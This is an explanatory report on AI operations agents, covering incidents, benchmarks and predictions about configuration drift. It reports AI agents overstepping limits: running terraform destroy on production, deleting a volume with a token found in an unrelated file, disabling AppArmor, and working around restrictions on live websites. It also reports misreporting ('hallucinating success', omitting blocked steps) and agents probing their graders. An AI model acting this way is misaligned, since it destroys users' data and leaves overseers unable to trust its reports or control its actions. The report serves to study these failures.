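Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, published an account of accidentally losing its production database through Terraform. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to AWS. To save a little money, he added that website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform.

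Grigorev had recently changed computers and left Terraform's recorded state on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to find and remove the duplicates. He then copied over an archive that contained the old state.

The agent put the old record in place and ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in Terraform's record. It reasoned that Terraform had created the duplicates, so removing them with Terraform would be cleaner. But the old record described the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's network, its servers and a database holding two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared with the database.

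Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, whose staff found a copy of the database that he could not see in his own account. They restored it about a day after the deletion. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself, and he has added deletion protection and backups that Terraform does not manage.

In this case Terraform worked correctly, and the agent's reasoning would have been sound if the record had listed only the duplicates. A plan for the same command would have listed the production database among the resources to delete, and someone reading it carefully could have stopped the command.

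#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software to car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described how Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production data during a routine task in a test environment. The agent had a credentials problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

By Crane's account, the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, though some later reports describe the credential differently. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove website addresses, but Railway did not limit it to that purpose, so it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

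Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old, and PocketOS's customers had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data within days and later changed its interface so that such deletions take effect only after a delay.

Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its advertised safeguards and Railway for its unrestricted tokens and backup design. Critics replied that PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could read it and kept no recent backup elsewhere. These criticisms are compatible, since a narrower token, a separate backup or a required confirmation would each have prevented most of the damage.

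The case also shows why a list of an agent's assigned permissions may understate what it can do. Nobody had assigned this agent the right to delete production data, but it could read a file containing a credential that granted that right.

### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to the Financial Times. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises that report and the company's response. Most details about the two largest incidents come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* repeats the main figures.

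| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What customers experienced | Wrong delivery times at checkout | About six hours without checkout, account details or prices |
| Reported cause | Partly Amazon's AI tool, Q | A configuration change that bypassed the formal approval tool |
| Reported losses | 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders | 6.3 million lost orders |

The 5 March outage led to more than 50 times as many lost orders as the 2 March outage, and its reported cause was a failure of change management rather than AI. Coverage that blamed AI for the whole week's outages was therefore misleading.

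Amazon says that only one of the incidents, presumably the one on 2 March, involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let one team's error affect more than it should have.

That describes why the damage spread, but the wrong advice still seems to have helped start it. The engineer had permission to make changes, so restricting an agent to read access would not have prevented this kind of mishap.

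Operations agents can rely on outdated documentation. AWS's agent keeps stores of notes about a customer's systems, and since November 2026 AWS's documentation has explained how to fill them from pages in Confluence, a widely used wiki program. If the pages are out of date, the agent may propose a change that suits a system that no longer exists, and an operator who doesn't know the pages are out of date may approve it.

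#### The dispute over AI's role

Amazon discussed the incidents at a meeting on 10 March. An early version of an internal document prepared for it named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, or someone may have checked the claim and found it wrong.

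Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the infrastructure of Amazon's retail website, wrote that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, according to CNBC. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) described the meeting as mandatory, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it was a regular weekly operations meeting.

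#### The 90-day restrictions

Amazon then imposed stricter rules on critical systems for 90 days. Engineers had to get two people to review a change, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces the company's central reliability rules. The documentation and approval requirement directly addresses the reported cause of the 5 March outage.

Press reports also said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve their AI-assisted changes. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that Amazon considers it inaccurate to suggest that every AI-assisted change now needs senior approval. In its own statement, Amazon goes further, saying it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

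The denial is consistent with the restrictions if the new rules apply to every change to certain systems, whether a person or a model wrote it. Such a rule is more practical than one aimed at AI because reviewers often cannot tell how much of a change came from a model, and the largest outage of the week apparently did not involve AI.

### Unintended actions at Anthropic

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

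In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. It took two months for anyone to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable.

Most of these were not infrastructure changes, so they are weak evidence of how often operations agents cause harm. But they resemble the PocketOS case, in which an agent that met an obstacle looked for another way to finish its task. They also include small actions that did not come to light through an outage. Anthropic, which develops the model and had more reason than most companies to watch it closely, missed the false tip for weeks.

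### Single acts and slow accumulation

Most of these mishaps were single destructive acts:

| Case | Who made the change | Access that made it possible | What did the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Agent | Direct access to the live database | One database command |
| Kiro (disputed) | Agent, by the Financial Times's account | An employee's role, broader than expected | Deleting and recreating one environment |
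| DataTalks.Club | Agent | The owner's own credentials | One Terraform command |
| PocketOS | Agent | A token in an unrelated file | One request to the hosting provider |
| Amazon, 2 March | Engineer, on an AI tool's advice | The engineer's own | One mistaken change |
| Amazon, 5 March | Engineer | The engineer's own | One unapproved change |

None of these incidents involved an agent making hundreds of reasonable changes that together exposed a system. In several, though, an agent acted on a weakness that people had created earlier. Someone at AWS had given an employee too broad a role, PocketOS had left a token in a file, and Grigorev had put two websites under one Terraform record. Each weakness had probably caused no trouble until then. As with the earlier outages, this pattern is only modest evidence that accumulated change contributed.

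The cases do not provide a failure rate either, because nobody has published how often agents have worked on live systems without incident, and companies have good reasons to keep their accidents private. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane published theirs voluntarily. The Kiro interruption became public because employees spoke to a newspaper about two months later.

Harm that builds up slowly would be much less likely to appear in such a collection. A deleted database stops a service within seconds, and the service's owner can usually identify the command responsible. Suppose instead that the online shop had given the contractor's September request to an operations agent, which opened port 8080 to everyone and closed the ticket. The shop would record the change as a success.

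If someone later stole the invoices, news coverage would focus on the theft. Investigators might trace it to the open port, but they would also find the March edit, written by one person and approved by another, that let the web server read the bucket. The agent would be one of several contributors, and it might not appear in the log under its own name.

Incident collections are also designed to record single events. The AI Incident Database gives each incident a date, and its editors entered 15 December 2025 for the Kiro interruption because reports said only that it happened in the middle of the month. An exposure that built up through three changes between March and September has no obvious date to enter. To find such harm, researchers would have to compare an organisation's access rules before and after it introduced agents, and a company that found its rules had loosened would have little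 reason to publish the result.

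## What tests of operations agents measure

A benchmark could reveal the slow harm that incident collections miss, because its designers know the system's initial configuration and can inspect every setting at the end. Most benchmarks for operations agents test incident response instead. Their designers break a working system in a known way, give an agent up to an hour to repair it, check that the service works again, and rebuild everything before the next task.

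### How a benchmark works

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, describe 90 problems of this kind. One involves a wrong port number:

1. The benchmark software deploys a small social network on a Kubernetes cluster and sends it artificial user traffic.
2. A fault injector changes the port for the service that handles user accounts, and some requests begin to fail.
3. The agent investigates. It can read logs and performance metrics, trace a request from one service to the next, and run any Kubernetes command.
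4. The agent submits a written diagnosis, then attempts a repair and submits again.
5. A second language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and a program checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

The researchers can also add noise, such as briefly restarting an unrelated program. Noise lowered the diagnosis rate of every agent they tested, because the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault.

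Older benchmarks, such as Microsoft Research's AIOpsLab, on which Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA, have simpler checks. According to a comparison in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench accepts one if the alert has cleared. Clark and colleagues point out that in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, an agent could clear the alert by repeatedly restarting programs, without fixing the defect.

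### Scores so far

Scores go out of date quickly. Jha et al. reported in *ITBench* that agents resolved only 11.4% of the original reliability scenarios. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) has 59 diagnosis tasks based on ITBench data. In each, a model reads recorded logs and alerts and names the components that caused the failure. A model that misses any cause scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of its named components that were real causes. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May 2026. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra is not in the top three.

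Three newer benchmarks test more than a quick recovery. Incident-Arena (Fu and colleagues) restarts repaired services to see whether the fix lasts. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether agents clean up afterwards. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps one system running while new faults arrive. The table also includes two results from *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which describes an operations agent of the same name.

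| Benchmark | Size | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab (Stratus, 2025) | 13 repair problems | 69.2% repaired | GPT-4o |
| ITBench (Stratus, 2025) | 18 repair problems | 50.0% repaired | GPT-4o |
| ITBench-AA | 59 diagnosis tasks | Score of 56.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SREGym | 90 problems | 60.7% diagnosed and repaired | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| InfraBench | 12 tasks | 77.8% of attempts perfect | Claude Fable 5 |
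| Incident-Arena | 20 tasks | 64.3% passed | Best of ten configurations |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 faults per run | 41.3 points out of 100 | Kimi K2.5 |

The first two rows of the table are out of date, and newer models than any in the table are already on sale. When Clark and colleagues ran Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, it repaired 83.3% of them but both diagnosed and repaired only 63.7%. The share it both diagnosed and repaired fell to 17.9% on 13 new kinds of problem, such as failing disks and overloads that continue after their trigger has gone.

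### What a successful repair leaves behind

InfraBench gives the best evidence that agents leave work unfinished. Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and coding tool, with three attempts at each task. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, but only 38.9% of the cleanup checks.

The cleanup figure comes from two tasks. In one, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, agents had to restore traffic and close the incident, but in 53 of 54 attempts they left the open-incident marker in place. In the other, agents often left packaging files and incorrect scheduler limits. These leftovers are minor, and two tasks are too few to establish a general rate. However, all 18 combinations, including the one with the best overall score, left some cleanup undone.

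Some agents also disabled safeguards. An automated review of InfraBench's command logs found two cases in which an agent broadly switched off AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs can do, on a seven-machine cluster, although only a single AppArmor profile was blocking the work. One of these agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, which had a perfect average score on that task, so the scoring did not penalise the missing safeguard.

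The checks can miss excess permissions in the same way. According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym do not check for side effects outside the repair. Incident-Arena does, and it fails an agent that grants overly broad access, damages protected data or changes something outside the task's permitted scope. Fu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which coding agents given incomplete instructions for operations work went beyond what they were permitted to do in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

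SREGym checks repairs on the live system and does not test whether an agent also updated the files that describe it. Around 40% of the changes Stratus made in SREGym used a Kubernetes command that edits live settings directly. If a company managed its cluster through infrastructure as code, each of these would be an out-of-band change, and the next deployment could bring the fault back.

### Stratus and its no-regression rule

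Stratus divides the work among four agents, which detect failures, diagnose them, repair them and undo unsuccessful repairs. Before each repair, it records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and compares the severity of the system's problems before and after. For a state *s*, severity is:

*μ*(*s*) = *w₁A* + *w₂V* + *w₃L*

*A* is the number of active alerts, *V* is the number of violated service agreements (such as a promised response time), and *L* is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* are positive numbers. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite. Stratus keeps a repair only if:

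*μ*(after) ≤ *μ*(before)

Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes a program offline, patches it and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 22 during the work and then falls to 11, so Stratus keeps the change. In another, the patch is faulty and severity ends at 30, so Stratus undoes everything and severity returns to 15.

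Chen and colleagues prove that with Stratus, severity never exceeds its starting value except while a repair is in progress. This holds because reading the system changes nothing, a repair that Stratus keeps cannot raise severity, and undoing a repair restores the earlier state. The proof assumes that undo works perfectly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. To make undo possible, Stratus refuses commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup location instead of deleting it.

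#### Harms that severity does not count

Suppose the online shop gives Stratus the contractor's access problem. The contractor's staff cannot open the diagnostic page, and this has raised one alert. With a weight of 1 for alerts, severity is 1. Any of these changes could reduce it to 0:

| Change | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|
| Open port 8080 to everyone | A path from the internet to customers' invoices |
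| Switch off the check that raised the alert | The original fault, with no warning |
| Start a second server for the contractor and abandon the first | A running server that nobody maintains |
| Correct the live firewall rule but not the Terraform file | A difference that the next apply will reverse |

The rule would keep all four changes. They are also reversible, so the ban on irreversible commands would not stop them. Severity could stay at zero through a hundred such repairs while unnecessary permissions kept accumulating.

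A stricter rule would also require the invariant *I* to hold after the repair:

*μ*(after) ≤ *μ*(before) and *I*(after) is true

Network verifiers and permission solvers could check part of this condition.

The assumption that only one agent makes changes is also hard to satisfy. Stratus can make its own agents take turns, but it does not control the shop's autoscaler or engineers. If an engineer closes a port while Stratus is making a repair, undoing the repair could reopen the port. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that researchers have not studied coordinated rollback across the files, databases and web services that a single agent may change. It proposes attaching an identifier to everything an agent does during a task, so that a program can undo that task without disturbing other agents' work.

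### Repeated changes to the same system

An experiment with Stratus shows how failed changes can build up. Chen and colleagues ran the agent with GPT-4o on AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems. With one attempt per problem, it solved two. When it could retry but had to start from the state its last attempt had left, it solved three. When it undid each failed attempt before retrying, it solved nine. The sample is small and the model is old, but the gap is large and suggests that failed repairs made the system harder to fix.

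Repeated edits to code can cause a similar problem. In tests by Vargas and colleagues, scanner feedback improved WizardCoder's security results but left it with far fewer well-formed files. Both experiments suggest that improving one measure can make something else worse. Neither experiment measures how security changes over dozens of rounds, and the results may not carry over directly to routine operations. A bad change to a live system is harder to discard than a bad version of a file, because the system also contains customers' data and other people's changes. Routine operations also involve separate tickets, each of which may succeed, rather than repeated attempts at one problem.

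SRE-Marathon comes closer to continuous operation. An agent starts work every two minutes with a full list of past alerts and its own saved notes. Over a nominal hour, the benchmark introduces about 60 overlapping faults, many of them through code or configuration changes that pass basic tests. It then runs for another 30 minutes without new faults. Agents earn points for grouping alerts correctly, finding the cause and repairing the fault, in that order.

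The best method, which combined fixed rules for grouping alerts with one model call per turn, scored 41.3 out of 100. A fixed set of scripted responses, with no language model, came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. In shorter runs, a simple agent repaired half the faults when there were five and 18.3% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full run. The shorter runs also gave it more time for each fault, so the number of faults may not explain the whole difference. Tian and colleagues chose inexpensive models and allowed 110 seconds per turn, so stronger models with more time might do considerably better.

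Tian and colleagues also measured the share of an agent's actions that were forbidden or affected services unrelated to the incident:

risk = (*n*ₒᵤₜ + *n*forbidden) ÷ (*n*executed + *n*forbidden)

Here *n*ₒᵤₜ is the number of actions on unrelated services. No agent attempted a forbidden action, but the simple agent's risk was 22% with one model and 35% with the other, while several other methods scored zero. This measure can detect an agent that interferes with the wrong service, but it would still count exposing the right service to the internet as within scope. The benchmark also removes each fault itself after 4 to 12 minutes, and 90 minutes is too short for a forgotten permission to interact with a change made months later.

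### Whether the record is complete

An engineer who finds an unexplained setting needs to know why someone changed it, but agents can repair a system without understanding the fault. In SREGym, Claude Code repaired the system in 54% to 60% of the cases it misdiagnosed. If an agent did this in a real company and logged its original diagnosis, the service would work but the log would give the wrong reason for the change. IBM and UC Berkeley examined 310 records of agents working on ITBench, using a list of failure types that includes "hallucinating success", where an agent wrongly concludes that its work succeeded.

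Drift could also go unnoticed if an agent didn't report that part of its work had been blocked. Suppose the shop asks an agent to close port 8080 in both the Terraform file and the live firewall. The agent cannot write to the file, so it closes the live port and reports only that the port is closed. The report is true, and a benchmark that tested only the port would pass the agent, but the next Terraform apply would reopen the port. The provider's audit log would show the firewall change but not the failed attempt to edit the file, so an engineer who saw that the file and the firewall differed might assume the file was right.

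Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026) warn in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* that an agent may act on old information or apply only part of a change, leaving a service that seems healthy but is unsafe, with too little evidence to explain what happened. A benchmark could test for this by blocking one step of a task and checking whether the agent's report mentions the blocked step.

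### A test that covers months of work

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) argues that an agent should get a higher level of authority only after tests at that level show that it can restore service with acceptable side effects. For an agent with permanent access, such a test would have to cover months of routine work on one system.

Some companies have used operations agents for long periods, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that every report of production use came from the company that built the agent. One system, DualLane, had an agent-caused error rate of 7.1% after more than a year. This kind of error rate probably leaves out harm that nobody has noticed, such as unnecessarily broad access.

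A long-run test could start with a copy of a real company's system and a list of invariants hidden from the agent. The agent would work through routine tickets, such as adding a server, giving a contractor access or closing an old account. Some tickets would be dangerous only in combination, like the port, the role and the network link that exposed the shop's invoices. Nobody would reset the system between tickets. After each one, a program would check every invariant and count unnecessary permissions, disabled checks, abandoned resources and differences between the files and the live system. The score would also have to include completed tickets, because an agent that refused every request would break no invariants.

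The most useful result would be how the risk per ticket changes over time. Let *hₖ* be the probability that ticket *k* breaks an invariant that held just before it. If *hₖ* rises although later tickets are no harder, the accumulated state is making each new change more dangerous. The outage studies could not establish this. To check that later tickets are no harder, the designers could run each ticket on a fresh copy of the original system. Having a team of engineers work through the same tickets would show whether agents do worse than people.

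Measuring such a trend would take many runs. At 200 tickets a week, an agent would handle 5,200 in half a year. Suppose the risk of a violation is one in 1,000 per ticket for the first 2,600 tickets and doubles for the rest. One run would produce about three violations in the first group and five in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twenty runs would produce about 52 and 104, which would be hard to explain by chance.

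A large company could afford the test. In InfraBench, 36 attempts with Claude Fable 5 cost about $58, or $1.61 each. At that price, one run of 5,200 tickets would cost about $8,400 and twenty runs about $167,000, not counting the servers or the human comparison. The test could also take less than half a year, because the designers could start each ticket as soon as the agent finished the last, much as SRE-Marathon ties its schedule of faults to the agent's turns.

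The designers would need to hide the audit well, because agents may look for it. In InfraBench, 22 of the 27 commands that reviewers flagged were attempts to find or inspect the grading system. The designers would also need a realistic mix of tickets, since too many dangerous combinations would exaggerate the risk and too few would understate it. A company's own ticket history would be the best source, but few companies would want to publish theirs because it would contain details of their security.

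## What the record of drift predicts for agents with routine operations access

Nobody has yet published a test that follows an operations agent through months of routine work, so predictions about such agents must be based on past causes of drift and accumulated change. Some of these causes were human weaknesses, such as haste and forgetfulness, which agents may not share. Others would affect any operator, because they come from the number of changes or from the fact that people complain about missing access but not excess access.

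### More changes and more combinations

If agents multiply the number of changes, systems should break their invariants more often, even if each change is as good as an engineer's would have been. A new change can combine badly with other new ones and with everything already in place. If a system contains *N* changes and *n* more arrive, the number of new pairs is:

*nN* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Suppose a system contains 10,000 changes, and the number arriving each quarter rises from 1,000 to 2,500. The number of new pairs formed each quarter then rises by a factor of 2.7, so in an established system new harmful combinations would increase only slightly faster than new changes, which rise by a factor of 2.5. But the total number of changes keeps growing, so each later change has more old ones to combine with.

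The number of changes has risen quickly at some companies. At Vercel, a hosting company, agents triggered more than half of the roughly six million daily deployments in June 2026, up from under 3% six months earlier, according to paddo's *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026). That count includes previews that never reach customers. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify has had to expand its capacity for reversing changes. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, the company's head of technology, blames the strain on the pace of change, not on poor AI-written code. Other companies may not have sped up as much. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) found no annual growth in the median team's activity on its main branch, the version of the code meant for release. As Bowley points out in *More code,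 less delivery*, that figure counts runs of automated build-and-test pipelines, so it does not measure deployments directly.

Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that its engineers merged about 2.5 times as many pull requests in early 2026 as before. Its incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Incidents per pull request were therefore about 30% below the old level in the first quarter and 15% above it in the second. Two quarters can't establish a trend, and Honeycomb concludes that incidents grew roughly in line with changes. The formula for pairs predicts almost the same growth, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures whether the extra incidents came from faulty changes or from bad combinations. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports a much larger rise in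 incidents per pull request, 242.7%, but Faros sells tools for measuring software teams, and the rise may partly reflect how its customers record incidents.

DORA's surveys also link AI to less stable releases. In 2024, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% increase in instability and a 1.5% decrease in throughput. A year later, Google (2025) found that higher adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. Google also tested whether AI reduces the harm from instability, perhaps by helping teams fix faults faster, and found no evidence that it does.

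These surveys are weak evidence about operations agents, because 61% of the 2025 respondents had never used AI in a largely unsupervised mode. The instability may also be temporary. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget (2025) that it was no surprise to see throughput improve before instability fell, and Google (2026) expects an unstable period early in adoption. The sample calculator in that DORA report uses an increase in the share of failed changes from 5% to 6%, but InfoQ (2026) notes that this increase is assumed rather than measured.

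Many of the extra changes may be harmless maintenance, and an agent could run a verifier before each one, which few engineers do. An organisation could test the prediction by using agents to make twice as many changes and regularly checking its whole configuration against the same invariants. Finding no more violations than before would refute the prediction. A fall in incidents alone would not, because excess access rarely causes an incident that anyone notices.

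### Access that agents request and keep

Agents that lack a permission will probably ask for more access and seldom give it back. They may share the incentives that lead people to accumulate permissions, because an agent judged by completed tickets has no reason to return access. Its requests will also often look reasonable to the approver.

The closest evidence concerns the permissions companies give agents at the start. According to Futurism, Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved in two outages did not need a second person's approval, which was unusual. Amazon disputes much of that account, and the account doesn't show how often agents request more permissions.

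Temporary credentials like those of AWS Ops Agent could prevent unused permissions from accumulating, because they expire automatically. But the customer still chooses the role that limits what operators can approve, and may widen that role whenever the agent gets stuck. The prediction would be wrong if, after a year of routine work, agents' roles contained no more unused permissions than at the start.

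### Agents and controllers that undo each other's work

Suppose an operations agent at the shop responds to slow pages by raising the number of web servers from four to six. A GitOps controller removes the extra two because the approved files specify four. The pages slow down again, so the agent adds two more. After several rounds, the agent may decide that the controller is at fault and pause it, and then nothing corrects other departures from the files.

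Such conflicts seem likely because agents often change live settings directly, as Stratus did in SREGym. Agents can also look for ways around obstacles, as the PocketOS agent did. Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025) treats the DynamoDB outage as a warning about agents because automation caused it and slowed the recovery. The comparison is loose, since the Enactors were ordinary programs with a timing fault and could not have investigated why their updates failed.

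After one reversal, a capable agent could find the controller in the audit log, read the approved files and propose an edit there. An ordinary autoscaler cannot do this, so agents might even settle old conflicts between controllers. An organisation could test the prediction by using its audit logs to count how often settings switch back and forth before and after it introduces agents. If the count did not rise, the prediction would have failed there.

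### Old documents and old settings

People often make an emergency fix without updating the documentation, which leaves it out of date. Suppose the shop responded to its December failure by reducing each web server's database connections from 25 to 20, but nobody updated the page of standard settings. An agent asked to restore the standard settings after a later fault would set the number back to 25, and the database could run out of connections again on the next busy evening.

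One of Amazon's March incidents began similarly, when an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated wiki. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance. Agents' notes could add to the problem, because an agent that repairs a system it has misdiagnosed may save the wrong explanation for the next agent.

However, an agent can compare a page's date with the audit log in seconds, which a tired engineer is unlikely to do at night. It can also correct the page after each change. A fair test would give agents identical tickets with either a current page or one a year out of date. If the agents left the systems in equally good condition, the prediction would not hold for them.

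### One mistake across many systems

Copies of one model are likely to repeat a mistake whenever they do the same kind of task, and one model may do most of an organisation's automated work. In June 2026, Honeycomb's records listed Claude Opus 4.8 on 366 merged pull requests, compared with 34 for the next most common model. If many companies choose the same model, the same mistake could affect all of them.

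More dangerous changes get through when another copy of the same model reviews them than when the reviewer is independent. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in one change in 1,000, and an independent reviewer misses a tenth of those mistakes. At 200 changes a week, about one dangerous change a year would get through. If the reviewer is another copy of the model and misses every mistake the first copy makes, about ten would get through.

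The evidence for shared habits is limited. In one InfraBench task, agents almost always left the incident open, whichever model they used. This suggests that switching models may not help much with some faults. But companies give models different instructions and run different systems, so the same habit may produce different settings. A shared mistake may also be easier to recognise once someone has found the first example.

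Researchers could test the prediction by collecting insecure settings that agents made at several companies. If two companies using the same model shared no more flaws than two using different models, the choice of model would matter little. Comparing both pairs with companies where people still write the configuration would show whether agents in general make more similar mistakes than people do.

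### Engineers who can no longer step in

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the work that automation leaves to the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate what they can, and the operator must watch the system and perhaps take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and enough understanding to diagnose the fault, and operators lose both when automation leaves them without practice. The first operators of an automated plant may manage because they once ran it by hand, but their successors won't have had that experience.

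*AI and the ironies of automation* applies the argument to people who supervise AI agents in office work, but the argument fits infrastructure well too. An engineer who has edited the shop's firewall for years may remember why the diagnostic page has no password, while one who has only approved agents' edits probably won't. At Honeycomb, pull requests with no recorded AI involvement fell from more than 400 a month in 2025 to 211 in four weeks of June 2026, so engineers there may already be getting less practice.

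Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. An agent that keeps adding servers to compensate for a slow database could do the same. Its log would record a series of successful repairs, and the engineers who eventually had to step in would not have seen the system in trouble for months.

Bainbridge's argument may be weaker for infrastructure than for a chemical plant, because engineers can read a configuration file at their own pace, practise on a copy of the system, and ask a model to explain old changes. An outage could also cut off the model, however. Teams could test the argument by periodically turning off their agents and having engineers repair a fault by hand in a copy. Bainbridge's concern would not apply if engineers who delegate most of their work stayed as fast and accurate as those who do it themselves.

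### The case that agents will reduce drift

People often bypass infrastructure code because the console is faster. An agent can write the code change as quickly as the manual fix, which removes much of the reason to bypass the code. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), the company's coding agents already edit configuration and carry out larger migrations, saving 60–90% of the time the migrations would take by hand.

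Agents could also prevent some drift. Before opening port 8080 in September, an agent could have read the firewall rule, the role and the program behind the diagnostic page, and noticed that together they would expose the invoices. It could then have refused, recorded why, and suggested another way to let the contractor's staff in. A human reviewer could have made the same check, but not before every edit.

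Agents might be most useful for removing access. An agent could spend hours finding out what one old permission is for, remove it from a copy of the system, run the tests, and then remove it from the live system while watching for denied requests. Few organisations can spare an engineer for this. Repeating the work every month could reduce the number of accumulated permissions, which careful approval of new ones cannot do.

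Large numbers of automatic changes need not be dangerous. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that its system for updating many programs at once, which predates its agents, has merged more than 2.5 million maintenance changes, most without human review. Honeycomb has had no spectacular failure caused by AI, which it credits to reviews, restricted permissions and feature flags. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) concludes that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses.

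Amazon similarly argues that any tool or person with the same misconfigured role could have caused the Kiro incident. If so, companies should concentrate on controlling access for people and tools alike. A narrow role protects a system from agents, but also from careless engineers and stolen passwords, which a rule about AI wouldn't cover.

Gizmodo replies that a person could have made the same error, but an AI agent did. Both points can be true, because the role determines which errors are possible, and their frequency depends on the operator's habits and pace. Suppose an operator misuses a broad role once in 100,000 actions. An engineer who takes 2,000 actions a year has about a 2% chance of doing so in that time. An equally careful agent that takes 100,000 actions a year has a 63% chance. Amazon's remedy is still correct, but fixing a misconfigured role is more urgent once an agent can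 use it.

The case for agents is strongest for work that tests can check. A test may catch one of Spotify's upgrades breaking a program, but tests don't catch a permission that is broader than necessary. Agents also do the work people assign them, and people don't file tickets asking for less access. InfraBench's agents often left cleanup undone, which suggests that companies should assign it as a separate job. If a company did this and still had more unused permissions and forgotten resources after a year, the claim that agents reduce drift would look doubtful.

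### Which access to grant first

A company can rank kinds of access by how much an undetected mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a change is harmful, *L* the loss that no reversal can recover, *r* the further loss per hour, and *t* the hours until someone reverses the change. The expected loss per change is:

*p*(*L* + *rt*)

Reversibility keeps *L* low. A reliable check before the change lowers *p*, and a check afterwards shortens *t*. A mistaken autoscaler limit that wastes $100 an hour costs $100 if someone corrects it after an hour. An open port with an expected loss of $2 an hour has an expected cost of about $70,000 over four years, roughly as long as Twilio left its folder writable.

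For most changes these numbers would be guesses, but the ranking needs only rough ones. It supports granting access in this order:

| Access | Can staff reverse it? | Can a program check the result? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read configuration and logs | Nothing to reverse unless information leaks | Mostly | Exclude passwords, access tokens and customers' data |
| Propose edits to infrastructure code | Yes, before anyone applies them | Yes, with a plan and a verifier | Use the agent's own account and record the reason |
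| Restart programs and adjust capacity | Usually within minutes | Yes, against fixed limits | Give each setting one owner and update the files too |
| Remove unused permissions | Usually, though something may fail meanwhile | Partly, through denied requests | Remove a few at a time and protect rarely used emergency access |
| Change firewall rules and network routes | The setting, but not any data theft | Partly, if the invariants exist | Check the whole result immediately before applying it |
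| Grant permissions | The setting, but not any use of the access | Partly | Require an independent approver and an expiry date |
| Delete data, or change backups, audit logs and the agent's own limits | Often not | A program can list the effects but not judge whether anyone needs the data | Keep these with people, and delay deletions |

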